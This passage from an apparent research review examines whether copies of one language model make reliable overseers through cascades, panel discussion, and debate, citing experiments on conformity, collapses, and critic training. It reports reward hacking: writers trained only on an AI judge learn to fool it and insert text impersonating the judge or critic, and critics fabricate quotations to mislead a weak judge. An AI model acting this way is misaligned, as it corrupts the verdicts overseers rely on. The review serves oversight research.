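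1. The first copy misses the flaw, which happens 30% of the time, and reports "safe".
2. The second copy also misses it and reports "safe".
3. The third copy finds the flaw. But it has one inspection in favour of "flawed" and two in favour of "safe", so the odds are 7 to 3 for "safe", and it reports "safe".
4. The fourth copy can work out that the third would have reported "safe" whatever it found. It learns nothing from that verdict, so it is in the same position as the third copy, and so is every copy after it.

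The first two copies both miss the flaw 9% of the time and both find it 49% of the time. In the other 42% of cases they disagree, their verdicts cancel out, and the third copy judges as if it were the first. A long line of reviewers therefore settles on the wrong verdict with probability $0.09/(0.09+0.49) \approx 15.5\%$, and adding more reviewers does not lower this figure. This is better than a single copy's 30% error rate, but only about as good as a majority vote of five copies that haven't seen each other's verdicts.

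The overseer may see ten reports of "safe" in a row. If these came from ten independent inspections, the odds that the program is safe would be about 4,800 to 1. In the cascade, the last eight reports add no evidence, so the odds are only 49 to 9, a probability of about 84%. Some of those eight copies may have found the flaw and reported "safe" anyway, without being dishonest. Copies of one model also tend to fail together on the first two inspections, so wrong cascades are more common among them than this example suggests.

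A panel discussion shows more of what each copy would answer alone than a chain of reviewers does, because every copy answers before reading the others' answers. Those first answers stay on record even if the copies later abandon them.

### What theory predicts

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), derive what happens if copies treat every answer they read as evidence. In their model, a copy reads a question $x$ and the panel's previous answers $z_1, \dots, z_n$. From these it infers an underlying concept $\theta$, which is roughly its idea of what the question is about, and it writes its next answer $z'$ from that concept. The key assumption is that the question and the other answers affect what the copy writes only by changing which concept it infers. For identical copies, this gives

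$$P(z' \mid x, z_1, \dots, z_n) \;\propto\; \sum_{\theta} P(z' \mid \theta)\,P(x \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)\,\prod_{j=1}^{n} P(z_j \mid \theta).$$

The first three factors describe how the copy would answer alone, and the product describes how the panel's answers change that. Each answer contributes its own factor, even though all the answers came from the same weights. Suppose a wrong answer is twice as likely under a mistaken concept as under the true one. Reading that answer from ten copies multiplies the odds on the mistaken concept by $2^{10} = 1024$. A copy that alone would have favoured the true concept by 100 to 1 now favours the mistaken one by about 10 to 1.

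Estornell and Liu prove three results about such panels:

- If all $n$ copies are identical, the probability that the most likely concept stays the same from one round to the next approaches 1 as $n$ grows.
- If $m$ answers point to the same concept, then as $m$ grows, that concept alone determines the next answer. The other answers stop mattering, and so does the question itself.
- The expected accuracy of the final answers falls as the number of copies with a shared misconception rises.

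A very large panel of copies should therefore settle on its majority view, right or wrong. The first two results describe what happens as the numbers grow without limit, so they apply less reliably to a panel of three or ten.

Choi, Zhu and Li reach a related conclusion in *Debate or Vote* (2025). They argue that discussion alone does not make copies more accurate on average, because a copy's belief in the right answer follows a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. A simplified version of the argument only requires counting. Let $X_t$ of the $n$ copies hold the right answer in round $t$. In the next round, each copy picks a panel member at random, possibly itself, and takes that member's answer. Each copy then has a chance of $X_t/n$ of holding the right answer, so

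$$E[X_{t+1} \mid X_t] = n \cdot \frac{X_t}{n} = X_t.$$

When copies adopt each other's answers at random, the number of right copies rises in some discussions and falls in others, but on average it stays the same. Eventually the panel becomes unanimous. If six of ten copies start out right, the panel ends up unanimously right 60% of the time and unanimously wrong 40% of the time, whereas a majority vote before the discussion would have given the right answer every time.

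The martingale argument assumes that copies are no more likely to switch to a right answer than to an equally popular wrong one. If right answers tend to come with better reasons, or if copies can recognise a right answer, discussion moves the panel towards the right answer and the argument fails. Whether this happens is an empirical question. It also matters whether discussion helps more than giving each copy a second attempt alone, and three studies from 2026 include that comparison.

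### Discussion against private revision

Bertalanič and Fortuna, whose study of Fermi problems measured shared errors in separate copies, also tested panels of ten copies of the same model. Each copy revised its answer twice, each time after reading the answers and shortened reasoning of the other nine. They tested three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on two sets of questions. GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with awkwardly large numbers, and MMLU-Hard contains multiple-choice questions in five subjects, including college physics and formal logic. Qwen2.5-7B answered 1,017 of the mathematics problems, and the other tests used 100 questions each. They ran every test three times.

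The experiment compared discussion with two controls. In private revision, each of the ten copies received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. In the noise control, each copy saw reasoning that other copies had written about unrelated problems. The table shows the percentage of questions each panel got right.

| Questions | Model | Single copy, one attempt | Discussion | Noise control | Private revision |
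|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 |

Private revision beat discussion in all six tests. The gap between discussion and the better control was statistically significant for Qwen and Ministral but not for Llama. Discussion also used between 2.1 and 3.4 times as many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Qwen's mathematics score more than doubled with discussion compared with a single attempt, but it rose slightly more when Qwen revised alone. A researcher who compared discussion only with a single attempt would have credited the peers with the gain.

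Discussion made the copies agree more. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90.1% of the Qwen copies in a panel ended with the same answer after discussion, compared with 81.7% after private revision, but the panel was right less often after discussion. An overseer who used agreement to measure reliability would have preferred discussion, even though it was less accurate.

The most striking result was in mathematics, where a Ministral copy that held the right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others. In 100 cases, private revision solved a problem that discussion got wrong. At least one copy had started with the right answer in 96 of these cases, and most of the panel had in 56. Ministral's trouble elsewhere was partly technical. In an earlier run on MMLU-Hard, 82% of its replies hit the length limit before giving an answer, and raising the limit reduced the gap between discussion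 and private revision from 26.3 points to 3.3. The length limit does not seem to explain the failure in mathematics, where nearly every reply contained a readable answer.

Bertalanič and Fortuna measure conformity with a "modal sycophancy rate", which reaches 85.5%. According to their appendix, the rate counts every copy whose answer matches the majority's, including copies that never changed their answers. It is therefore not the chance that a copy abandons its own reasoning for the majority's answer, which is how they describe it. In the noise control, the rate on four-option questions was about 25%, which is what chance alone would produce. The rates at which copies changed their answers are more informative. In mathematics, Qwen copies dropped 6.9% of their right answers during discussion, compared with 6.2% when they revised alone.

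### Answers that change without peers

A copy may change its answer just because somebody asks it again. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these changes from those caused by peers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, the benchmark that Goel and colleagues also used. The researchers then took 1,040 questions on which the copies had disagreed, which gave them 5,200 answers. Each copy reconsidered its answer under three conditions: seeing nothing from its peers, seeing the other copies' answers, and seeing both their answers and their reasoning.

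On questions that divided the copies, where the model was presumably unsure, copies changed 37.0% of their answers without seeing any from their peers. Seeing the others' answers raised this to 46.9%, and seeing their reasoning raised it to 50.6%. So most of the changes that an observer might have attributed to discussion would have happened without it. The rates were lower on a complete set of 198 hard science questions, where copies changed 8.8% of their answers when the researchers asked them to answer again and 16.7% when they asked them to reconsider.

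Hao and colleagues then looked at the 3,277 answers that had stayed the same in the private condition. When the copies saw their peers' answers, they dropped 960 of these (29.3%) for an answer that a peer had given. The researchers call this strict conformity. Of the 960 changes, 349 were from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. However, one private attempt does not prove that an answer is stable, so some of the 960 might also have changed on a second one.

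These totals understate how much the copies favoured right answers over wrong ones, because many wrong copies had no peer with the right answer. A fairer comparison uses only the cases where exactly one of a copy's four peers disagreed with it. In those cases, wrong copies switched to a right peer's answer 18.9% of the time, while right copies switched to a wrong peer's answer only 6.3% of the time. So copies were more likely to switch to the right answer than away from it, contrary to the martingale argument's assumption. This happened even though the copies saw no reasons for their peers' answers, perhaps because the model found the right answer more plausible once a peer had suggested it.

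Even so, discussion did not make the group more accurate than private revision did. The vote on the first answers was right on 76.22% of all 4,900 questions. The vote was right on 77.35% after private revision, and on the same share after a discussion with full reasoning. Compared with private revision, discussion made 107 group answers newly right and 107 newly wrong, and the whole procedure used 57% more tokens. On the questions that had divided the copies, their individual accuracy was higher with discussion (45.9%) than with private revision (42.2%). But the result of a vote does not change when a fifth copy joins four that are already right. Hao and colleagues note that Choi, Zhu and Li also found that the vote on the first answers accounts for much of the benefit attributed to discussion.

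The number of peers giving an answer also influences copies more than whether the answer is right. In a further experiment, Hao and colleagues chose four peer answers to show each of 250 copies that had given a wrong answer. When none of the four was right, 5.6% of the copies ended up with the right answer. The figure rose to 14.0% with one right peer answer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. In the actual discussions, 49% of the wrong copies that had kept their answer in private had no peers with the right answer, and only 11% had a majority of peers with it.

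A peer's reasons can also mislead a model. The researchers selected 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to sway, told it that its earlier answer was correct, and had a single peer present a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave no argument and 87.0% of the time when the peer gave a plausible but false one. Without an argument, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus adopted the wrong answer much less often (20.0% and 23.4%), but the false argument raised their rates to 37.2% and 54.4%. Because of how the cases were selected, these rates do not describe ordinary discussions.

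### Collapse and correction

A panel's accuracy before and after discussion can hide many changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) therefore counts collapses and corrections separately. In its panels, three copies of one model discussed each question for three rounds. The table shows the results for GLM-4.6 on 200 MMLU-Pro questions.

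| | Right after discussion | Wrong after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Right before discussion | 146 | 6 (collapses) |
| Wrong before discussion | 5 (corrections) | 43 |

Accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%, which looks as if almost nothing had happened, but the panel's verdict had changed on 11 questions.

Across 6,925 discussions, Li and colleagues counted 253 collapses, about 59% of which began in the first round of discussion. Right majorities collapsed 2.2% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 10.2% for Phi-4-mini and 47.6% for one Qwen model. Sonnet and Llama copies changed their answers at almost the same rate, yet Llama's right majorities collapsed four times as often, so willingness to revise does not explain the difference.

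An overseer worried about collapse could ignore the discussion and keep the initial majority answer, which Li and colleagues call freezing. They calculated that freezing 6,525 of the discussions would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. Freezing every discussion is better only if a collapse is more than 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction. A more selective rule, tuned to freeze only the panels where freezing was predicted to have a net benefit, never froze any.

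A different rule, which froze a panel whenever the majority changed in the first round, did slightly better on a separate set of 1,255 discussions that included models especially prone to collapse. It prevented 74 collapses but also blocked 56 corrections. Hao and colleagues found the same trade-off when they encouraged independent thinking in the copies most likely to conform. Among those copies, harmful answer changes fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably improve.

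The 804 corrections are the best evidence that letting copies reconsider can do more good than harm, but they do not show that reading peers' answers caused the improvement. Freezing removes both the discussion and the later attempts, and Hao and colleagues' results suggest that copies would have made some of these corrections alone. Some corrections may also have come from resolving ties. When three copies gave three different answers, Li and colleagues treated the alphabetically first answer as the majority answer, so a panel with no majority could be counted as wrong before discussion.

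Li and colleagues dealt with both problems in a follow-up. They compared discussion with private revision starting from the same first answers, and treated ties as undecided. The study covered twelve combinations of model and question set, with 2,000 questions in each. When a tie counted as wrong, discussion was more accurate in all twelve, by 1.4 to 4.8 points. But private revision left more ties, and when a tie that included the right answer earned partial credit, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of discussion to 0.4 points in favour of private revision.

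Discussion produced more right answers than private revision in all eleven tests of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. The difference was statistically clear in seven. It was largest for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on 1,324 hard mathematics problems, where private revision got 50 fewer right than discussion. More reasoning made both collapses and corrections rarer. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned at medium instead of low effort on 2,000 questions, collapses fell from 43 to 33 and corrections from 78 to 49.

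In these eleven tests, discussion was much better at settling divided panels than at overturning wrong majorities. There were 322 collapses in total and only 281 corrections, though one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, accounted for about half the collapses. Accuracy still rose overall because another 325 panels began without a majority and ended with the right answer.

### Why the studies disagree

Bertalanič and Fortuna recommend private revision, Hao and colleagues found no difference for the group, and Li and colleagues found that discussion did better. Model size does not explain these different results. Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their mathematics test with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, and private revision again did better, by 63.0% to 58.6%. Li and colleagues, counting ties as wrong, found that discussion did better even for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

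Reasoning may explain a little more. When Bertalanič and Fortuna tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, discussion scored higher than private revision on MMLU-Hard (90% to 87%) but slightly lower in mathematics (72.0% to 73.6%). They used only 100 questions of each type. Li and colleagues found that discussion did better for models both with and without reasoning, so that result does not require reasoning.

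The results don't divide neatly by type of task either. Ministral scored 27.6 points lower with discussion than with private revision in mathematics, but only 3.3 points lower on multiple-choice questions. Yet Li and colleagues, using different models, found some of their clearest gains from discussion in hard mathematics.

The number of copies and the treatment of ties probably matter more. Three copies can easily give three different answers, and discussion then helps them settle on one. A panel of ten is more likely to have a leading answer, and Bertalanič and Fortuna broke the remaining ties in favour of the answer whose supporters claimed the most confidence, so discussion had fewer ties to settle. This fits the follow-up by Li and colleagues, where most of discussion's advantage disappeared once ties earned partial credit.

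Other details of the procedure could also matter. Bertalanič and Fortuna's copies read up to nine shortened arguments and had little room to reply, while Li and colleagues' copies read the responses of two peers. Discussion still trailed private revision in Bertalanič and Fortuna's panels when each copy saw only two peers. But when they raised the temperature, private revision's score on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7% to 60.0%, and discussion moved slightly ahead, at 61.7%. Because the result depends so much on temperature, it is a poor basis for a general rule.

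Apart from Ministral's failure in mathematics, discussion and private revision mostly differ by a few points in either direction. No experiment has yet varied the panel size, the scoring of ties and the model separately, so the conflict remains partly unexplained. There is a much stronger case against judging discussion by comparison with a single attempt, because all three studies found that copies also correct themselves without peers.

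### Discussion without an answer key

In all three studies, the researchers could tell a collapse from a correction because they knew the right answers, which an overseer usually doesn't. If a panel reviewing a program changes its verdict from "flawed" to "safe", the copies may have corrected a false alarm or dismissed a real flaw, and the overseer can't tell which from the change alone. Li and colleagues found that panels which disagreed at the start were more likely to collapse, but early disagreement also came before corrections. An overseer can therefore use it to identify cases that need attention, but not to decide which side is right.

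Multiple-choice questions also make correction easier than it would be in a real review, because a copy only has to recognise the right answer on a list, whereas a copy reviewing a program has to find the flaw. Discussion can spread a discovery through the panel, but it helps much less when every copy misses the same flaw. Hao and colleagues found that only 5.6% of wrong copies reached the right answer when no peer had it. On the other hand, reviewers of real programs can often run tests or look up facts, which none of these experiments allowed.

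The consequences of a tie also differ. An undecided panel earns no mark on an exam, so settling a tie looks like progress, but for an overseer a divided panel can be a useful warning that a person should take a closer look. In the twelve comparisons by Li and colleagues, private revision left more panels divided but turned fewer right majorities into wrong ones. That might be better for a monitor, even though it scores worse on an exam. The break-even figure of 3.2 can't show whether it is, since it comes from exam questions and mostly small models. A developer would need separate estimates of how often discussion leads the copies to drop a correct alarm and how often it leads them to raise one they had missed at first.

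One study, Qian's *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026), did use questions without an answer key. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 questions of political and social opinion. Some groups were copies of one model, and others mixed different models. For each reply, Qian told the model to be friendly and seek common ground, to be neutral, or to be hostile and test the other's position. The models reported strong agreement in 71–96% of their replies under friendly instructions, depending on the group, but in only 10–19% under hostile instructions.

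In at least 92% of comparisons, a model chose the same option after the discussion as before it. Copies of one model were also reluctant to disagree, even when told to be hostile. In two-member discussions under that instruction, 71% of their replies leaned towards agreement and 12% towards disagreement. In groups of unrelated models, 44% of replies leaned towards disagreement. Opinion questions have no right answer, so Qian's results cannot show whether the models should have changed their answers. But they do show that an overseer who reads only the transcript could mistake a model's obedience to an instruction for real consensus or dissent.

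## Can two copies of one model hold a useful debate?

Rewarding a copy for winning an adversarial debate gives it a reason to object, but no knowledge that its opponent lacks. So a second copy might point out a mistake to the judge that the first copy could have noticed but didn't, though it can't supply facts that the first copy doesn't know.

### The argument that copies gain nothing

Irving and colleagues saw shared weights as an advantage because they make the debaters equally strong. *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight* (Young, 2026) argues that shared weights eliminate the benefit of debate.

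Young represents every possible answer $y$ as a vector $h(y)$, which one can picture as an arrow. The answers that model A can represent lie in a subspace $V_A$, like a flat plane inside a larger space. Another arrow, $w$, has length 1 and points towards better answers. An answer's score is how far it reaches in that direction, $\langle w, h(y)\rangle$. The best score A can reach alone is the length of the shadow that $w$ casts on A's subspace (its projection, $\Pi$):

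$$K = \lVert \Pi_{V_A} w \rVert$$

Young then assumes that a debate between A and B can reach any answer in their combined subspace. The shadow of $w$ on that larger subspace has two parts at right angles to each other. One is A's own shadow, of length $K$. The other has length $\eta$ and lies in directions that only B can contribute, so $\eta$ measures the relevant knowledge that B has and A lacks. By Pythagoras's theorem the pair can reach $\sqrt{K^2+\eta^2}$. If A is the better of the two models, the gain from debate is

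$$\Delta = \sqrt{K^2+\eta^2} - K.$$

With $K = 0.8$, the gain is 0 at $\eta = 0$, about 0.006 at $\eta = 0.1$, and 0.2 at $\eta = 0.6$. For small $\eta$ the gain is roughly $\eta^2/(2K)$, so a little private knowledge adds almost nothing. Two copies have the same subspace, so $\eta = 0$ and the debate reaches the same score that one copy could reach through RLAIF. Young expects models fine-tuned from a common base to differ only slightly, so they would gain little outside their specialities.

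The theorem is about knowledge, and Young attributes differences in knowledge to differences in training data. Copies with different documents in their contexts could still provide each other with new information. But if a developer gives both debaters the same question and files, there is no such difference between them.

### What the theorem leaves out

Young acknowledges that real scoring rules are not linear. A principle such as "be helpful, harmless and honest" combines several conditions, some of which have thresholds. This hardly matters for copies, because if two debaters can produce exactly the same answers, pooling their answers adds nothing under any scoring rule. A nonlinear rule would change the gains at $\eta = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.6$, but the gain for copies would still be zero.

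The zero also depends on assuming that debate helps only by pooling what the debaters know, and that the judge always gives an answer its true score without the debaters' help. A judge who could do that would not need debate. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for judges who can't see what is wrong with an answer until somebody shows them.

Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to a polished but false proof and 0.8 to a plain, correct one. A model trained alone on this judge's scores learns to write the false proof. If a second copy of the model points out the step that fails, and the judge lowers the false proof's score to 0.2, the model learns to write the correct proof instead, even though neither copy knew anything the other didn't.

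Young discusses imperfect judges but treats their errors as noise that makes no difference when the debaters share all their knowledge. That is reasonable for random errors, but a model can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors.

Another of Young's results shows a difficulty with debates between different models, even though Young's argument seems to favour them. Suppose two models could reach a score of 1 by combining their knowledge, 0.7 if each argues only for itself, and 0.2 if one contributes and the other doesn't. Each receives the joint score, plus a bonus if it argues for itself. With a bonus of 0.1, both do better by contributing (1 against 0.8). With a bonus of 0.4, the first to move does better by arguing for itself (1.1 against 1), the second follows, and the score drops to 0.7. A strictly zero-sum debate gives the debaters no share of the joint score, so they have even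 less reason to combine what they know.

### Finding a mistake without knowing more

A copy can find a mistake in another copy's work because writing an answer and checking it are different tasks. The evidence comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). In the experiments, one model (the proposer) wrote an answer, a copy of it (the critic) agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model (the judge) decided whether the answer was right.

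The five models used as debaters solved 60–74% of the problems alone. As critics, the same models correctly judged 76–91% of answers. A critic that approved every answer would be right only as often as the proposer, so their higher accuracy reflects actual checking.

One problem was to write a program that builds a tree, a branching structure of linked points, in which the sizes of all the subtrees add up to a given number. For $n$ points this sum can't be smaller than $2n-1$, but the proposer's program rejected only sums below $n$. With three points it would attempt sums of 3 and 4, which are impossible. The critic, a copy of the same model as the proposer, found the error by deriving the correct minimum. The judge had approved the program when it saw no critique, but after reading this one it built its own test case and rejected the program.

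### Debaters with assigned sides

The simplest way to make copies disagree is to assign one to each side. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested this on nine sets of questions, with copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as debaters. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models. Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can question it. But consultancy was a weak baseline, because the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time.

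A judge who answers without help is a harder baseline to beat. Debate beat it when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, but had a small advantage or none on the other questions, including mathematics and logic. The study also involved no training, so its results are weak evidence of what debaters would learn to do over time. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did train debaters, by having a model debate against itself on reading questions with two possible answers. Each debater had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Training the debaters made the judge more accurate.

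In a more recent paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate each other. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One copy defended the true statement and the other the false one, in three turns of up to 100 words each. The researchers required each copy to keep to a consistent line of argument because they feared that models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position and express it in different words.

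Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. People who heard from a single consultant didn't improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). However, the researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, and the debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing. If these judges had dropped their first beliefs and guessed, that would account for about half of the gain.

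None of the AI judges was a copy of the debaters, and their results varied. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4, from the same family as the debaters, fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. At least one weaker model did correct itself, so the paper's title is too sweeping. Many of the AI judges probably knew the facts already, which left little room for improvement.

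These experiments show that two copies can argue opposite sides well enough to help some judges. However, the researchers supplied both answers and made sure one was true. Outside an experiment, an overseer often has only the answer that a model proposes. If that answer is wrong and the model can't think of the right one, the overseer has no correct answer to assign to the other copy.

### Debaters that choose their own side

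Copies that choose their own sides may have nothing to debate, because they often prefer the same answer. Irving and colleagues' rules allow the copies to give identical answers, and the judge then learns only that they agree.

In their 2024 experiments, Kenton and colleagues tried a compromise called open debate, in which one copy chose its answer and the other had to oppose it. For comparison, a consultant chose an answer and defended it alone. The consultant was equally convincing to the judges whether its answer was right or wrong. With an opponent, the judges were slightly less accurate when the debater had chosen the right answer but much more accurate when it had chosen the wrong one. So a copy that has to object can be useful even when it would otherwise have agreed.

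Elasky and colleagues gave the critic a completely free choice and compared the results with a baseline in which a proposer defended its own answer without a critic. They tested five pairs of models on 976 programming problems or 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The final column of the table follows from the rates they report for the critics.

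| Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score with a critic (points) | Wrong answers, all | Wrong answers, where the critic agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 26.4% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 37.5% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 39.5% | 25.6% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 32.4% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 34.9% | 19.3% |

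The critics agreed with the proposer on 67–82% of the questions, so most of these "debates" contained no dispute. Answers that the critic endorsed were wrong less often than answers in general, but when two copies of Opus 4.6 agreed, they were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

The critics endorsed between 22% and 53% of the wrong answers they examined, but objected to only 1–5% of the right ones (16% for the smaller Qwen model). The main weakness of a critic that can choose its side is therefore missed errors, with false alarms much less common.

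The judge improved clearly in three of the five pairs. In those pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had told it. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had a critique to read. Elasky and colleagues had an AI model review samples of the verdicts. The gpt-oss judge had done its own checking for 67–82% of the correct verdicts it reached without a critic, and for 16–31% of those it reached with one.

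In one case, a copy of gpt-oss acting as the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved the program.

A single critique of the first copy's work by a second copy produced the whole improvement, and the rebuttals that followed neither helped nor hurt. Adding a second copy that proposed and defended its own answer did not produce the same benefit. On the programming problems, it left one judge's score roughly unchanged and lowered the other's.

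Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule about when critics help. The size of the gain also depends on the judge's instructions. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pair's 14-point gain shrank to 7.3 points, mostly because the judge did better without a critic. In the same team's earlier trial on another set of programming tasks, judges approved 90% of wrong answers after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers blame faulty tests and ambiguous instructions in the task set, and they later found problems in 57% of its tasks.

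### How a reward for winning changes the critic

The critics in that experiment received no reward for their verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested the effect of rewarding the critic. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult mathematics problems, using the same weights for the writer, which solves the problem, and the critic, which argues that the solution is wrong. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model from the same family, whose weights stayed fixed.

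The researchers sampled the judge's verdict on each solution eight times. The writer earned $r$, the fraction of verdicts in its favour, and the critic earned $1-r$. If six verdicts favoured the writer, for example, the writer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The judge never saw the official answers, which the researchers used only to measure progress. They compared this setup with one in which the writer trained on the judge's verdicts without a critic.

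| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Automatic check against the official answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the official answers. Later in training, the writer without a critic learned to fool the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding the critic kept accuracy near its peak, and the judge's verdicts still tracked whether answers were correct. This stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without official answers cannot tell when to stop training.

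This also directly tests the case where Young's formula gives zero. The writer and critic had identical weights and saw the same problem, yet the critic improved the result. The theorem's mathematics is sound, but it assumes a judge that can't be fooled, and the judge in this test could be fooled.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end it rarely did, even though the standard prompt told it to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. A second prompt, which asked for the strongest case against the solution, led to the same behaviour. Qian found that instructions largely determined whether models expressed agreement or dissent, but here the training reward outweighed the instructions.

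The reward explains why. Suppose a solution is correct, but a trivial complaint wins the critic two of the judge's eight verdicts. The critic receives a reward of 0.25, whereas it would receive nothing if it conceded and all eight verdicts favoured the writer. Objecting has a higher expected reward than conceding whenever it has any chance of success, so a critic that learns to maximise its reward stops agreeing. Preliminary versions that allowed a draw did no better than training without a critic, and sometimes did worse.

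When a critic objects to nearly every solution, good or bad, the overseer can't use the mere fact of an objection to tell which solutions are bad. The judge has to assess what the critic claims. Some of the trained critic's claims were useful, such as pointing out a step that the writer had skipped, but others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

When critiques had no length limit, the critic won almost every time because the judge favoured long arguments. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which also left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. They think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless the developer restricts the players.

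The problem got worse when they weakened the judge by removing its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. The critic then invented quotations from the writer's solution and accused the writer of misreading the problem, and the judge often believed these claims. Letting the writer reply raised accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached with a critique alone. Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals did not help, but their critics had not learned to bluff, so the two results are compatible.

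Kenton and colleagues did only a few training runs, all on mathematics. They counted several solutions to the same problem as separate pieces of evidence, so the two-point difference is less certain than their statistics suggest. They also trained the debaters at a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the game stable. Slower learning could explain part of the delay before the judge's verdicts got worse, but the writers also behaved differently. The writer trained without a critic learned to insert text impersonating the judge or the critic in almost all its solutions, while the writer trained with a critic did not.

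Kenton and colleagues also describe a less encouraging result from a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier mathematics problems using a Qwen model. The writer became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious criticisms. Kenton and colleagues say one key difference is that the Qwen model could already solve and judge most of its problems before training. They think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by limiting the length of its reasoning.

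### Flaws that neither copy can see

Rewarding a critic for winning can overcome its reluctance to object, but the critic still has to find the flaw. Suppose a model produces 100 wrong answers. A copy acting as critic can see what is wrong with 70 of them, but before training it objects to only 40. Rewarding it for winning could raise that to 70, but the other 30 would still look right to it, for the same reason they looked right to the copy that wrote them.

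The trained critic will also object to those 30, because it gets no reward for conceding. But it can only raise the kind of objection it raises to correct answers. The judge may reject some of the 30, but it would reject correct answers on the same grounds, so changing the critic's incentives gives the judge no way to tell the 30 from correct answers.

Training might shrink the blind spot, within limits. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded responses more common. If the critic notices a certain kind of flaw once in a thousand attempts, and the judge accepts the point, training can make the critic notice it more often. But if the critic never notices the flaw, or explains it correctly and the judge doesn't believe it, there is no rewarded attempt to reinforce.

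The second obstacle may be serious. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues froze the writer and used the official answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when they rewarded it for that, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict.

Copies can also miss a flaw together without having a true blind spot. In a trial on competition mathematics, Elasky and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B a problem about handing out sweets to 25 students. The proposer settled on one interpretation of the question and got 300, which was wrong. The critic checked the arithmetic, found the reasoning sound and endorsed the answer without questioning the interpretation. On the grid puzzles too, most of the critics' mistaken endorsements came from accepting the proposer's idea of the rule.

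A critic might have interpreted the question differently if it hadn't seen the proposer's interpretation. Its error would then be a form of conformity, and a reward for finding fault could help. The reward wouldn't help if the critic would have misread the question the same way on its own, because both copies would share the error. Critics endorsed 22–53% of wrong answers, which must include both kinds of error and perhaps cases where the critic had doubts but didn't express them. The experiment doesn't separate these cases, so the percentages are not estimates of the models' blind spots.

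Assigning sides doesn't remove the problem either. A copy told to attack an answer will always produce an attack, but the attack may not identify the real error. In the study by Carro and colleagues, one debater always had the truth to defend, so the results can't show how copies would perform on a question that neither can answer.

### When the judge is a copy too

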